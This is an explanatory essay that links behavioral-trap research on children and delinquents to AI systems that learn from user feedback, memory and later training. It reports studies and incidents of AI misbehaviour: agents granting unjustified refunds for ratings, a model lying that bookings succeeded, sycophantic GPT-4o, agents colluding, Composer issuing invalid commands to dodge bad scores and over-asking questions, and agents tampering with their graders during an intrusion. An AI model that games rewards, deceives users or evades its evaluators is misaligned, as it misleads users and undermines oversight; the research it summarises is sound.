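Another difficulty is that a successful behavioral trap can change what the learner wants. A boy who has spent a year in a gang may say he is satisfied with it, and so may a girl who has spent a year in a chess club, so their satisfaction doesn't show whether the community is good. It helps to ask learners what they want before training starts, and to ask both current and former members of the community about it. Trainers can also teach skills that are useful in several settings, so that a learner who comes to dislike one group can join another.

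### Changing the behavior, the community or the support

If a setting works against a trained behavior, a practitioner can choose a different behavior, change the community or keep the contrived support in place. Choosing a different behavior usually takes the least effort. It works when an acceptable behavior can get the learner what the misconduct did. A boy who interrupts lessons with jokes might do well in the school play, where he would still get laughs. It does not help a girl in an institution where her peers admire only delinquency.

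Sometimes a change in one person's behavior changes how the community treats that person. Platt briefly describes work from 1969 by Roland Tharp and Ralph Wetzel with delinquent children. Scoldings, police chases and the admiration of friends had all reinforced the children's misconduct. Tharp and Wetzel found a teacher or adult friend who saw the child every day and could give marks for better behavior, which the child exchanged for treats such as extra television or horseback riding. Within a few weeks, parents, teachers and police began to treat the child differently and friends began to admire other things, so Tharp and Wetzel could withdraw. This is a behavioral trap in Baer and Wolf's sense. Platt does not mention how often the method failed.

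In other cases the practitioner has to change the community directly. The Good Behavior Game, which Wolf and two colleagues introduced in 1969, divides a class into teams that win privileges by breaking few rules, so pupils have a reason to stop encouraging disruption. Remarks published by the National Academies list the game among programs likely to reduce the spread of problem behavior between peers. A more drastic option is to move the learner. In 1998 Patricia Chamberlain and John Reid reported an experiment that randomly assigned 79 boys with serious records of offending to group care or to specially trained foster families. The foster families supervised the boys closely and limited their contact with delinquent peers. The boys in foster families had fewer criminal referrals afterwards. The experiment is good evidence for the whole program, but it does not show how much of the benefit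 came from separating the boys from other delinquents.

If neither the behavior nor the community can change enough, the only option left is to keep the contrived support. Staff may need it as well as learners. Sanson-Fisher and Jenkins concluded that staff needed an outside reward stronger than the approval they got from the girls for leaving them alone.

Wolf's own work with young offenders led to a similar conclusion. In 1982 Kathryn Kirigin, Wolf and two colleagues compared 13 group homes run on the Achievement Place model with nine other homes. During treatment, fewer residents of the Achievement Place homes were involved in alleged offenses, but in the year after they left, the difference was not significant. In 1987 Wolf and two other colleagues proposed treating serious delinquency as a lasting handicap and placing some young people with supportive families for years, possibly into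 adulthood. This is a much larger commitment than a few months of praise in a preschool, and a program that expects its clients to need it has to find the families and the money before the first placement.

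## What happens when an AI system learns from its deployment?

A child on a playground learns from how other children respond, even if nobody planned it, but an AI system learns from its users only if its developers have built a way for users' reactions to change its later behavior. Most chatbots and coding assistants run on a language model, a program that produces text by calculating with billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use, so thanking or scolding the model doesn't make any of its answers more or less likely.

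A deployment signal is any measure of a system's behavior in use, such as ratings, purchases or passed tests, that feeds back into the system or its successors. The signal can change later behavior through four main routes, called update channels.

| Update channel | What changes | What may happen after users praise an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation context and stored memory | The text the model reads before it answers | The same model, with the praise in its notes, answers the next request in a similar way |
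| Weight updates from use | The weights, within hours or days | The updated model gives such answers more often |
| Retraining on logged feedback | The weights of a later version | The current model stays the same, but its successor gives such answers more often |
| Choice of which model to keep | Which version people use | No version changes, but the one that earned more praise replaces the others |

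Even warm responses from users therefore do not reinforce a model with fixed weights and no memory, though they may affect its successors. When a child is rewarded, that same child's behavior changes, but good ratings for one model can change a different model.

Developers also decide which user reactions the system learns from. A playmate's smile affects a child directly, but a user's "thanks" can change the model's weights only after software records it as a success, and the software can misclassify it.

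### Learning from a stored history

Memory can change an AI system's behavior quickly because the system doesn't need to be retrained. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer service agent that could take actions as well as answer questions. The agent kept records of past cases and customers' ratings, and the researchers tested it after every ten cases. Its behavior stayed about as safe as before until the sixtieth case, then abruptly became less safe. Shortly before this change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Afterwards it relied on refunds to get good ratings.

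This sequence closely fits the definition of reinforcement, since a customer supplied a consequence, the memory preserved it, and the behavior became more frequent. But it is a single simulated series with ten test questions. A broader comparison used 40 invented cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, with memories the researchers wrote themselves. Leading models of 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, copied past successes in ways that harmed users or the business in more than 60 percent of cases, but never did so without the memories. The memories clearly caused the bad choices, but the researchers designed them to suggest a harmful shortcut, so the figure doesn't indicate how often real records would have this effect. Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves reduced the average rate of unsafe choices from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

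An AI system can become more harmful without being rewarded for harmful behavior. In another test, a coding agent worked on software problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it had used. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 percent before the test to 54.4 percent with the stored strategies in its context. Nobody had rewarded it for writing harmful code, so the drop looks like a side effect of advice about completing coding tasks. A developer who checked only whether users were rewarding bad behavior would miss this change.

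Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, also studied models whose weights stayed fixed while their history grew. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool for mathematics. Then they had the model attempt up to five easy problems, kept the results in its context, and tested it on hard ones. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The model lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it.

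Using the tool therefore takes an extra 0.5 points off the score. On an easy problem, it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5 / 1.2, or about 42 percentage points. On a hard problem, the threshold is 10 percentage points. A model that can usually solve easy problems unaided is right to skip the tool on them, but it shouldn't carry that habit over to hard problems. In one trained version, tool use on the hard problems fell from 57.3 to 17.2 percent after five easy ones, and accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.2 percent. The version without this training also used the tool less, but its accuracy fell only from 54.8 to 50.3 percent. The training had therefore made tool use more common without making it durable. Han and colleagues treat the change as a loss of alignment, meaning that the system no longer behaves as its developers intended. Skipping a useful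 tool is a fairly mild example, though, and accuracy fluctuated between rounds.

Their experiment on collusion is closer to a behavioral trap. Eight agents each chose whether to collude, and collusion succeeded only if enough of them joined in. Success multiplied a colluder's capital by 1.2 and failure by 0.8, while an agent that stayed out kept what it had. Colluding therefore increased an agent's capital on average only when the chance of success was more than one half. After each round, the agents saw what the others had done and how it had turned out.

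When collusion needed only two or four agents to succeed, early successes led more agents to join over the three rounds, even though the researchers had trained some versions not to collude. When it needed six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. This is a tipping point like the one for the child learning to play with others, but it depends on how many agents join in rather than on one learner's skill. In other cases, the trained behavior lasted. In a bargaining game, a model trained to keep to its assigned role did so fairly consistently for six rounds, while the untrained version departed from its role more and more often.

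### User ratings and flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's responses and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

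OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because of the positive user signals. The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured much the same approval that the new reward signal had encouraged.

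The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Being able to restore an earlier version is an advantage over the human cases, because a teacher cannot return a child to how he was before his classmates started laughing at his jokes.

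The episode is good evidence that user approval can help a bad update get released. It shows less clearly how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI had combined several changes and called its explanation an early assessment. The company also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

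In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon regret, but it would help less if they grow attached to the flattery, as a boy may to his gang. OpenAI's later decision to let concerns about behavior block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, addresses the problem more directly.

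Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown a more extreme version in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its answers. They then repeatedly trained it toward highly rated conversations and away from poorly rated ones.

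In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error that they could not see. They tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because they rewarded this.

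Few real people would reward such answers, so the researchers reduced the share of susceptible users to 2 percent. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. To see how so small a group can have this effect, suppose, with invented numbers, that encouragement raises ratings by 0.5 points among the susceptible 2 percent and lowers them by 0.5 among everyone else. A model that encourages everybody lowers its average rating by 0.48 points, while one that encourages only the susceptible users raises it by 0.01. In behavioral terms, the harmful answers are under stimulus control, cued by anything in the conversation that suggests a gullible user.

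This makes the behavior hard to find. The trained models often scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which did not contain the cues that trigger the behavior. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, and it stopped the lies about bookings. But the trained model then learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

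The researchers simulated the users and wrote the instructions that determined what those users would reward. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when ratings are exploitable, but not how common such ratings are. The GPT-4o episode suggests that real users' ratings can also be exploited, at least by agreeable answers.

### Competing for an audience

An audience can also reward misleading content without any individual asking for flattery. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In one variant, they also trained it to predict what the audience members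 thought of the two messages.

They then compared the trained models with the untrained ones and had GPT-4o check the messages for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for the variant that learned from the audience's thoughts. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9 percent of direct comparisons with the untrained one.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
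|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six rows, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist campaign language and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media also became more common in both models.

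The paper's best-known figures make the trade-off look neater than it was. Its summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. The most striking figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, is paired correctly, but it reflects a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts became more accurate even as they won more of the audience.

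It is also unclear whether the audience was rewarding the misleading content itself. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches won almost no more often than before, yet the rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, or from about 9 misleading pitches to 15 on a test set of 1,024 products. Training may have encouraged more specific claims, which give a model more chances to be wrong. Comparing accurate and misleading pitches for the same product would show which ones the audience preferred.

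El and Zou checked one result with people. Participants read pairs of product descriptions from Llama and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. This is very close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness seems real. But the participants never received the products. A customer who opens the package and finds that the watch case isn't silicone knows more than one who has only read the description, and may leave a different rating.

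### Products that improved through use

People's behavior can be a much better deployment signal when they have to live with the result. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Tencent that suggests code as programmers type. Programmers accept some suggestions, fix others and ignore the rest. The researchers trained the model to suggest the code that finally remained in each gap it had tried to fill, so nobody had to press a rating button.

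Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 37.6 percent for the model trained on this feedback and 25.0 percent for the version trained without it. So the model had probably learned more than the habits of Tencent's own programmers.

Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality. A second model had shortened the training examples so that a person could check each one within seconds, and short suggestions may be easier to accept. This probably does not explain the whole improvement, because the system's share of all new code inside the company also rose, from 35.2 to 38.3 percent. The researchers also filtered code with errors, exposed passwords and other bad habits out of the training data. They acknowledge that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a temporary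 workaround.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, updates its model much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects users' reactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the result. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

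The same training reinforced two unwanted behaviors. Composer, the model, sometimes has to issue commands to read a file or run a program. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer could avoid a bad score on a task it was likely to fail by issuing an invalid command, and it began to do so. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written, and its rate of editing began to fall sharply. The developers fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing how they calculated rewards.

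Avoiding a bad score resembles the negative reinforcement in Patterson's coercion theory, except that the penalty is a number in a training program. In both cases, the fault lay in how the company converted use into reward, and users probably did not prefer the new behavior. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each exploit works like a bug report. This is plausible for failures that users notice, but an edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in the code for months and still count as a success.

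Improvement is easier when the system can do little except the task the company wants. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes software that learns from completed sales to rank potential customers for the sales staff to pursue. In a 160-day A/B test, it increased successful sales by 4.7 percent in one provincial market and 8.7 percent in another, though the smaller gain was barely statistically significant. The software doesn't talk to customers, so it cannot raise its score by flattering or misleading them.

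*AIGQ* (2026) reports that in a ten-day test on the shopping site Taobao, daily updates based on clicks increased the click rate on suggested searches. This is weaker evidence of benefit to shoppers, because the test measured the same behavior that the training rewarded. The whole system also increased orders by 10.31 percent over 30 days, but that comparison included much more than the daily updates.

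A signal can also be informative but too narrow to use alone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn more "Love Reactions", which users can add to a message. These reactions correlated with users continuing to use the product. Across ten past updates, the rate predicted by a model had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. But used alone, the model gave too much weight to a positive tone, so the developers recommend combining it with separate checks for accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

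### Nightly learning and polite users

Most of these studies cover a few rounds of training or a single product. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed small models through 127 simulated lives that lasted up to a year. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal device. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, and a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Each night, training adjusted a small set of added weights to make such attempts more likely, leaving the original weights unchanged.

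Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online store where the model reads a request, searches and buys something. A regular exam on 50 separate tasks scored it from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, Kongsilp compared several ways of judging the attempts, with these average scores after two weeks:

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
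| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgment | 27 |
| The model's own judgment plus the user's words | 23 |
| Nothing (no training) | 14 |

Models that judged themselves improved quickly, reaching an average of 55 after a week, but then lost most of the gain. Longer training did not help. Five models that judged themselves and also received user feedback reached an average of 52 around the sixth day, but averaged 5 after a year. One model that learned from true outcomes was still at 61. Scores also declined with four different designs for the added weights, so the decline probably did not depend on one way of storing what the model had learned.

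Most of the improvement in the models' scores came from learning to finish a purchase. Before training, they bought something on only 19 percent of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, they bought something on 99 percent, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. A model that collapsed had mostly stopped buying. The results may not apply as well to subtler skills.

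Kongsilp then built a separate model to score users' reactions. It had no access to what the shopping model had done, and the nightly training never changed it. An early version worked fairly well with simulated users who stated plainly whether they were satisfied. Kongsilp next made the users more realistic by having them sometimes give vague answers or thank the assistant politely and leave. One shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for less than $60. The shopping model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and said goodbye. The second version of the scoring model gave this reaction the highest possible score.

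Three of the five models that learned from this reader collapsed after the first night and never recovered. Each had trained on one to three such failures, and with so few examples that night, even one could be a large part of the training. Once a model had almost stopped buying, it also had few successful purchases to learn from, like a child whose play has fallen below the tipping point. The other two did well, reaching 55 and 57 after two weeks.

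A third version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. If not, the model learned nothing from the reaction. On recorded reactions, this reduced the share of polite complaints and give-ups that the reader labeled as success from 15.8 to 1.0 percent. This was not an independent test, because Kongsilp had written the new labeling guide after seeing the earlier failure and included an almost identical farewell as an example. The stricter reader also missed more real approval.

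Four of the five models using this reader scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 for models that learned from the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after training on a single polite failure. The other four later fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. Their training examples were still mostly correct, but they got only about two successful attempts a day to learn from, while the models that learned from true outcomes got about 20. Having so few examples may explain the decline, but in an earlier experiment some models kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Limiting a model to two true successes a day would help show whether scarcity is the cause.

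Across 97 of the two-week lives, models that learned from a larger share of failures tended to end with lower scores. The rank correlation was strong, at −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces mostly failures and so has more of them to learn from. The correlation was weaker, at −0.61, among the lives that did not use the true outcome.

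The first night offers better evidence because the models had not yet diverged. Of the 20 models that used one of the three readers, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything. Still, nobody randomly assigned which models would train on a failure. Unlike the rest, the models trained on true outcomes also had no second attempts at failed tasks, and so no training on pairs of better and worse attempts, which may explain some of their advantage.

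### When users cannot see the result

Even a system that interprets a user's reactions perfectly cannot learn from them what the user never knew. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. The customer cannot see the company's database, which records the real result. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights. The model did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said nothing else was needed.

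The reader correctly judged such thanks to be sincere, but 80 percent of the conversations it accepted for training were failures. Over 30 days, the 1.7-billion-parameter models that learned from these conversations went from completing 23 percent of the exam tasks to 4 percent. The smaller models learned from fewer conversations and fell less, from 21 to 15 percent.

Learning from true outcomes did not fully prevent the decline. The larger models trained this way fell from 23 to 13 percent, and with only three lives in each group, their overall advantage at the end over the models trained on reactions was not statistically reliable. The advantage was clearer on airline tasks, where they finished at 35 percent and the models trained on reactions at 2 percent. About three quarters of the true successes had come from airline conversations, which were easier for the small models. As these models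 improved on airline tasks, they fell from 32 to 10 percent on phone support, which they never practiced. Their training examples were all correct but covered too narrow a range of work.

The booking experiment by Williams and colleagues had the same problem, because the simulated users could not see that the booking had failed. A programmer whose code won't run finds out much sooner than a traveler whose flight was never cancelled. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning an item or cancelling an order, because people are less likely to do these things out of politeness. A developer who uses these actions has to wait for them, perhaps for weeks, and then connect each one to the conversation that caused it.

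## Can a learned disposition survive selection and later training?

Even an accurate deployment signal may reward good behavior only for a while. A coding assistant might learn to ask before deleting files because programmers object when it doesn't, and its developers might then train it further with software that checks only whether the code runs. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model this kind of sequence mathematically to work out how long the first lesson lasts. They call learning from what people reward "socialization".

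Brennan and colleagues begin with an incident from the summer of 2026. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents separate cybersecurity tasks, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform many AI developers use. Outside investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the incident does not show how the agents came to behave this way. They use a model to explore the possibility that an environment rewarding only finished tasks favors agents that finish tasks by any means.

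### Copies that share one fate

In the model, many copies of an agent face the same situation at the same time, such as a request to send a confidential document. Each copy takes either a task action, which finishes the job (sending the document), or a conduct action, which follows a rule (withholding it). The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves the same number of new copies, and the rest leave none. The new copies inherit a tendency, such as an 80 percent chance of taking the task action. A lineage is a population of such copies, for example all the running copies of one AI model.

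Suppose the environment rewards the task action in 80 percent of generations and the conduct action in the rest. A copy that always takes the task action is rewarded 80 percent of the time. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which happens after five generations on average. If 80 percent of the copies take the task action and 20 percent take the conduct action, copies are rewarded only 68 percent of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but some always survive.

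The table follows four lineages through ten generations, eight of which reward the task action. Each rewarded copy leaves two new ones.

| Copies taking the task action | Chance that a copy earns a reward | Size after ten generations (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

To see why 80 percent does best, let p be the share of generations that reward the task action and f the share of copies that take it. If each rewarded copy leaves m new ones, the lineage grows by a factor of mf when the environment rewards the task and m(1 − f) when it rewards conduct. These factors multiply over time, so long-run growth depends on their average logarithm:

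G(f) = ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

As f increases, the middle term rises at a rate of p/f and the last term falls at a rate of (1 − p)/(1 − f). The two rates are equal when p(1 − f) = (1 − p)f, which simplifies to f = p. The curve bends downward everywhere, so this is the only maximum. The lineage therefore grows fastest when it takes each action as often as the environment rewards that action.

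Subtracting the growth of any other mix from this maximum gives the loss per generation:

G(p) − G(f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero only when the two match. For the 95 percent lineage it is 0.8 ln(0.80/0.95) + 0.2 ln(0.20/0.05), or about 0.14. The lineage therefore loses about 13 percent of its relative size in each generation, and after ten generations it is a quarter as large as the matching one. Smaller departures lead to much smaller losses. At 85 percent, the divergence is only about 0.009.

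### Fixed rules, fixed weights and learning

A developer rarely knows p in advance. Brennan and colleagues compare three ways of setting an agent's mix. A task-only policy always takes the task action. No other policy grows faster in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only task completion, so good results there are little help in predicting what happens once conduct matters too.

A fixed-weight policy weighs the value of the task against the seriousness of breaking the rule, using the same weights in every situation, and turns the result into a probability. A valuable enough task therefore outweighs any rule. Brennan and colleagues tested this in an invented environment of 144 situations. In 60 of them, people never rewarded the task action. With the best weights for that environment and a fairly serious violation, the policy has a 0.5 percent chance of breaking the rule when the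 task is worth 1, 29 percent when it is worth 3, and 78 percent when it is worth 4. People never reward breaking the rule in these cases. Giving the task's value no weight avoids the problem, but the policy then takes the task action at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it.

A learned policy keeps a count for each situation. If the lineage has met a situation n times and the environment rewarded the task action k times, then the share of copies that take the task action next is

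f = (1 + k) / (2 + n)

The 1 and the 2 represent two imaginary earlier observations, one in each direction, so an unfamiliar situation starts at 50 percent. The count does not include the task's value, so a more valuable task does not make a violation more likely.

After 20,000 generations, the learned policy's growth loss was about 0.005 per generation, compared with 0.074 for the fixed weights. But it took about 1,260 generations to overtake the fixed weights, and in one simulated history it still broke the rule more often than they did in 20 of the 60 forbidden situations. The comparison also somewhat favors learning, because developers who train language models on human feedback don't usually apply two fixed weights everywhere. Brennan and colleagues accept that real reward models can weigh the same considerations differently in different situations.

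The counting rule does not require any individual copy to learn. Suppose many lineages each have a fixed mix, spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent task actions. If the environment rewards conduct once, the lineages with more conduct grow more, and the population's average share of task actions falls from one half to one third, as the formula gives for n = 1 and k = 0. So a developer who only chooses which versions to keep can shift behavior in the same way as one who retrains a single model. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats selection and learning as separate channels, since selection changes how common each lineage is, while learning changes what a lineage passes on. Selection alone cannot produce a mix that no existing lineage has.

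### How later training undoes the lesson

If a lineage has met a situation ten times and people rewarded conduct every time, its chance of taking the task action is 1/12. Developers then move it to a sandbox, where the task action is always rewarded. After n exposures there, the chance is (1 + n)/(12 + n), which reaches one half when n = 10. In general, returning the chance to one half takes as many sandbox exposures as there were exposures to people. This protection depends on history, as resistance to disruption does in behavioral momentum, but it depends on the number of past exposures rather than on how richly they were rewarded.

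Violations begin long before the reversal. If an evaluator checks one randomly chosen copy at each sandbox exposure, the chances that the chosen copy follows the rule on the first four checks are 11/12, 11/13, 11/14 and 11/15. The chance of seeing no violation in all four checks is their product, 0.447. So by the fourth check the evaluator has more likely than not seen a violation, while roughly three quarters of the copies still follow the rule. The calculation agrees with the figure that Brennan and colleagues report.

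The gap between the first violation and the reversal widens with a longer history. After h lessons in conduct, the chance of a violation is about 1/h at the first check, 2/h at the second and so on. These chances add up to roughly n²/(2h) after n checks, so the wait for a first violation grows only with the square root of h. In the table, a hundred times as many lessons makes the wait for reversal a hundred times longer, but the wait for the first violation less than ten times longer.

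| Memory | Lessons in conduct | Sandbox exposures until half the copies take the task action | Sandbox exposures until a violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Keeps everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Keeps everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Fades by 10% per exposure | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Fades by 10% per exposure | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

Those figures assume one check per exposure. If the evaluator checks 100 copies each time, then by the same formula, the first violation after 1,000 lessons is likely to come at the fourth exposure instead of the 37th. A company with many thousands of copies in use should therefore expect some violations almost as soon as the training changes.

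A learner whose memory fades moves a fixed fraction of the way, each time, toward whatever the environment just rewarded. If that fraction is 10 percent, seven sandbox exposures are enough to reverse its earlier training, however long that training was. Such a learner keeps its good conduct only if it regularly returns to people who reward that conduct. Fading memory helps when people's judgments change, because old lessons lose their influence.

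An agent that remembers everything also retains bad lessons. If it starts with 100 exposures in a sandbox, it takes the task action 99 percent of the time in a situation where people never reward that action, and people then need about 100 exposures to bring the rate back down to one half. For such an agent, the order of training matters less than the total amount of each kind. If developers begin with a long period of task-only training and then add a short course in conduct, the course probably won't outweigh the earlier training.

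### Small neural networks

Real AI systems don't keep a tally for each situation, so Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks, with two layers of 32 units, in the same 144 situations. They varied how the networks learned and which observations they trained on. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and others learned by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded actions. Some trained only on the newest observation, while others also drew on their whole history, a method called replay.

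Only the predicting network with full replay came close to matching how often people rewarded each action. After 20,000 generations, its growth loss was 0.0011, lower than the counting rule's 0.0048. Without replay, the loss was 0.13. The reinforcement-trained networks had losses above 1 because they moved toward always taking whichever action people rewarded more often.

The networks then spent 3,000 generations in the sandbox, or about 21 exposures to each situation. Afterwards, the predicting network with full replay took the task action 12 percent of the time in situations where people had never rewarded it, close to the counting rule's 13 percent. Without replay, predicting networks took it more than 97 percent of the time after only three or four exposures. Longer training in conduct delayed reversal only in the network that replayed it. After 14, 139 and 1,389 conduct exposures per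 situation, that network took 15, 129 and 1,197 sandbox exposures to reverse. The network without replay reversed after one exposure in all three cases.

The reinforcement-trained network with full replay held up best and kept following the rule almost every time. This is probably because its record still contained far more rewards for conduct than for the task, and it had learned to choose whichever action won more often. The network fails by the model's growth measure because it never hedges in situations where people are divided. A developer who cares mainly about the forbidden situations might well prefer it anyway, since the growth loss measures how fast copies multiply rather than how much harm they do.

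Behavior in unfamiliar situations was less reassuring. When the task was worth twice as much as anything in training, the reinforcement-trained networks broke the rule 83 percent of the time without replay and 69 percent with it. The ordinary predicting networks averaged 8 and 9 percent. Another predicting network broke the rule 43 percent of the time, even though it received an extra input marking the forbidden situations. These figures are averages of five runs that varied widely.

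The experiments support the idea that keeping old experience in the training data protects old lessons. They are weak evidence about language models, which are much larger and can generalize from written rules. Brennan and colleagues propose testing the same combinations on an open-weight language model.

### Learned conduct or a built-in ban?

A learner of this kind never quite stops breaking a rule. Over 139 exposures to a forbidden situation, it commits about 4.5 violations even if people reward good conduct every time. A developer could instead build in a prohibition, so that the agent never takes the task action in that situation, whatever it experiences. Intermediate options include starting the learner with a strong belief against the action, equivalent to 10,000 earlier lessons, or with a 99 percent belief that the ban is absolute.

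The table compares them. The last column gives the chance that a group of 100 copies survives 139 exposures if the developer was wrong and people reward the task action 5 percent of the time. It assumes that the operator restores the group to 100 after each exposure.

| Starting point | Expected violations if the rule is right | Sandbox exposures to reverse 100 lessons | Survival of 100 copies if the rule is wrong |
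|---|---|---|---|
| No strong belief | 4.5 | 100 | 92% |
| Worth 10,000 lessons | 0.014 | 10,099 | 0.1% |
| 99% sure of an absolute ban | 0.010 | 100 | 4% |
| Prohibition | 0 | Never reverses | 0.1% |

The 99 percent belief that people never reward the forbidden action is fragile. A single reward for that action in a sandbox disproves it, and the system then behaves like an ordinary learner. The belief equivalent to 10,000 lessons changes gradually, so it lasts much longer.

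The case for a prohibition is strongest if one violation can end the whole deployment, for instance because a regulator shuts it down. With 100 copies and 139 exposures, the deployment has a 25 percent chance of surviving under the belief worth 10,000 lessons and a 37 percent chance under the 99 percent belief. Only a prohibition guarantees survival, provided the rule is right. If the rule is wrong, experience will not correct the prohibition. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend prohibitions for particular situations where developers are sure of the rule, and learning where human judgment is uncertain or may change.

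### Where the assumptions matter

A mistaken prohibition is deadly only if a copy that misses a reward leaves no copies of itself. Few customers would permanently abandon an assistant because it once declined to send a document. Suppose a copy that refuses a rewarded task still leaves half as many copies as a successful one, while a copy that commits a violation leaves none. Always refusing is then the fastest-growing policy as long as people reward the task no more than half the time. A learner can also refuse every time while its estimate of how often the task is rewarded stays below one half. After 100 lessons in conduct, such a learner commits no violation in at least its first 100 sandbox exposures, whereas the original learner probably commits one within 12.

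Leniency toward violations has the opposite effect. In the 80/20 case, if a violating copy keeps a tenth of its usual offspring, the best share of task actions rises from 80 to 89 percent. If it keeps a fifth, the best policy is to take the task action every time. So a weak penalty can remove the advantage of good conduct, even though the environment rewards it in one generation out of five.

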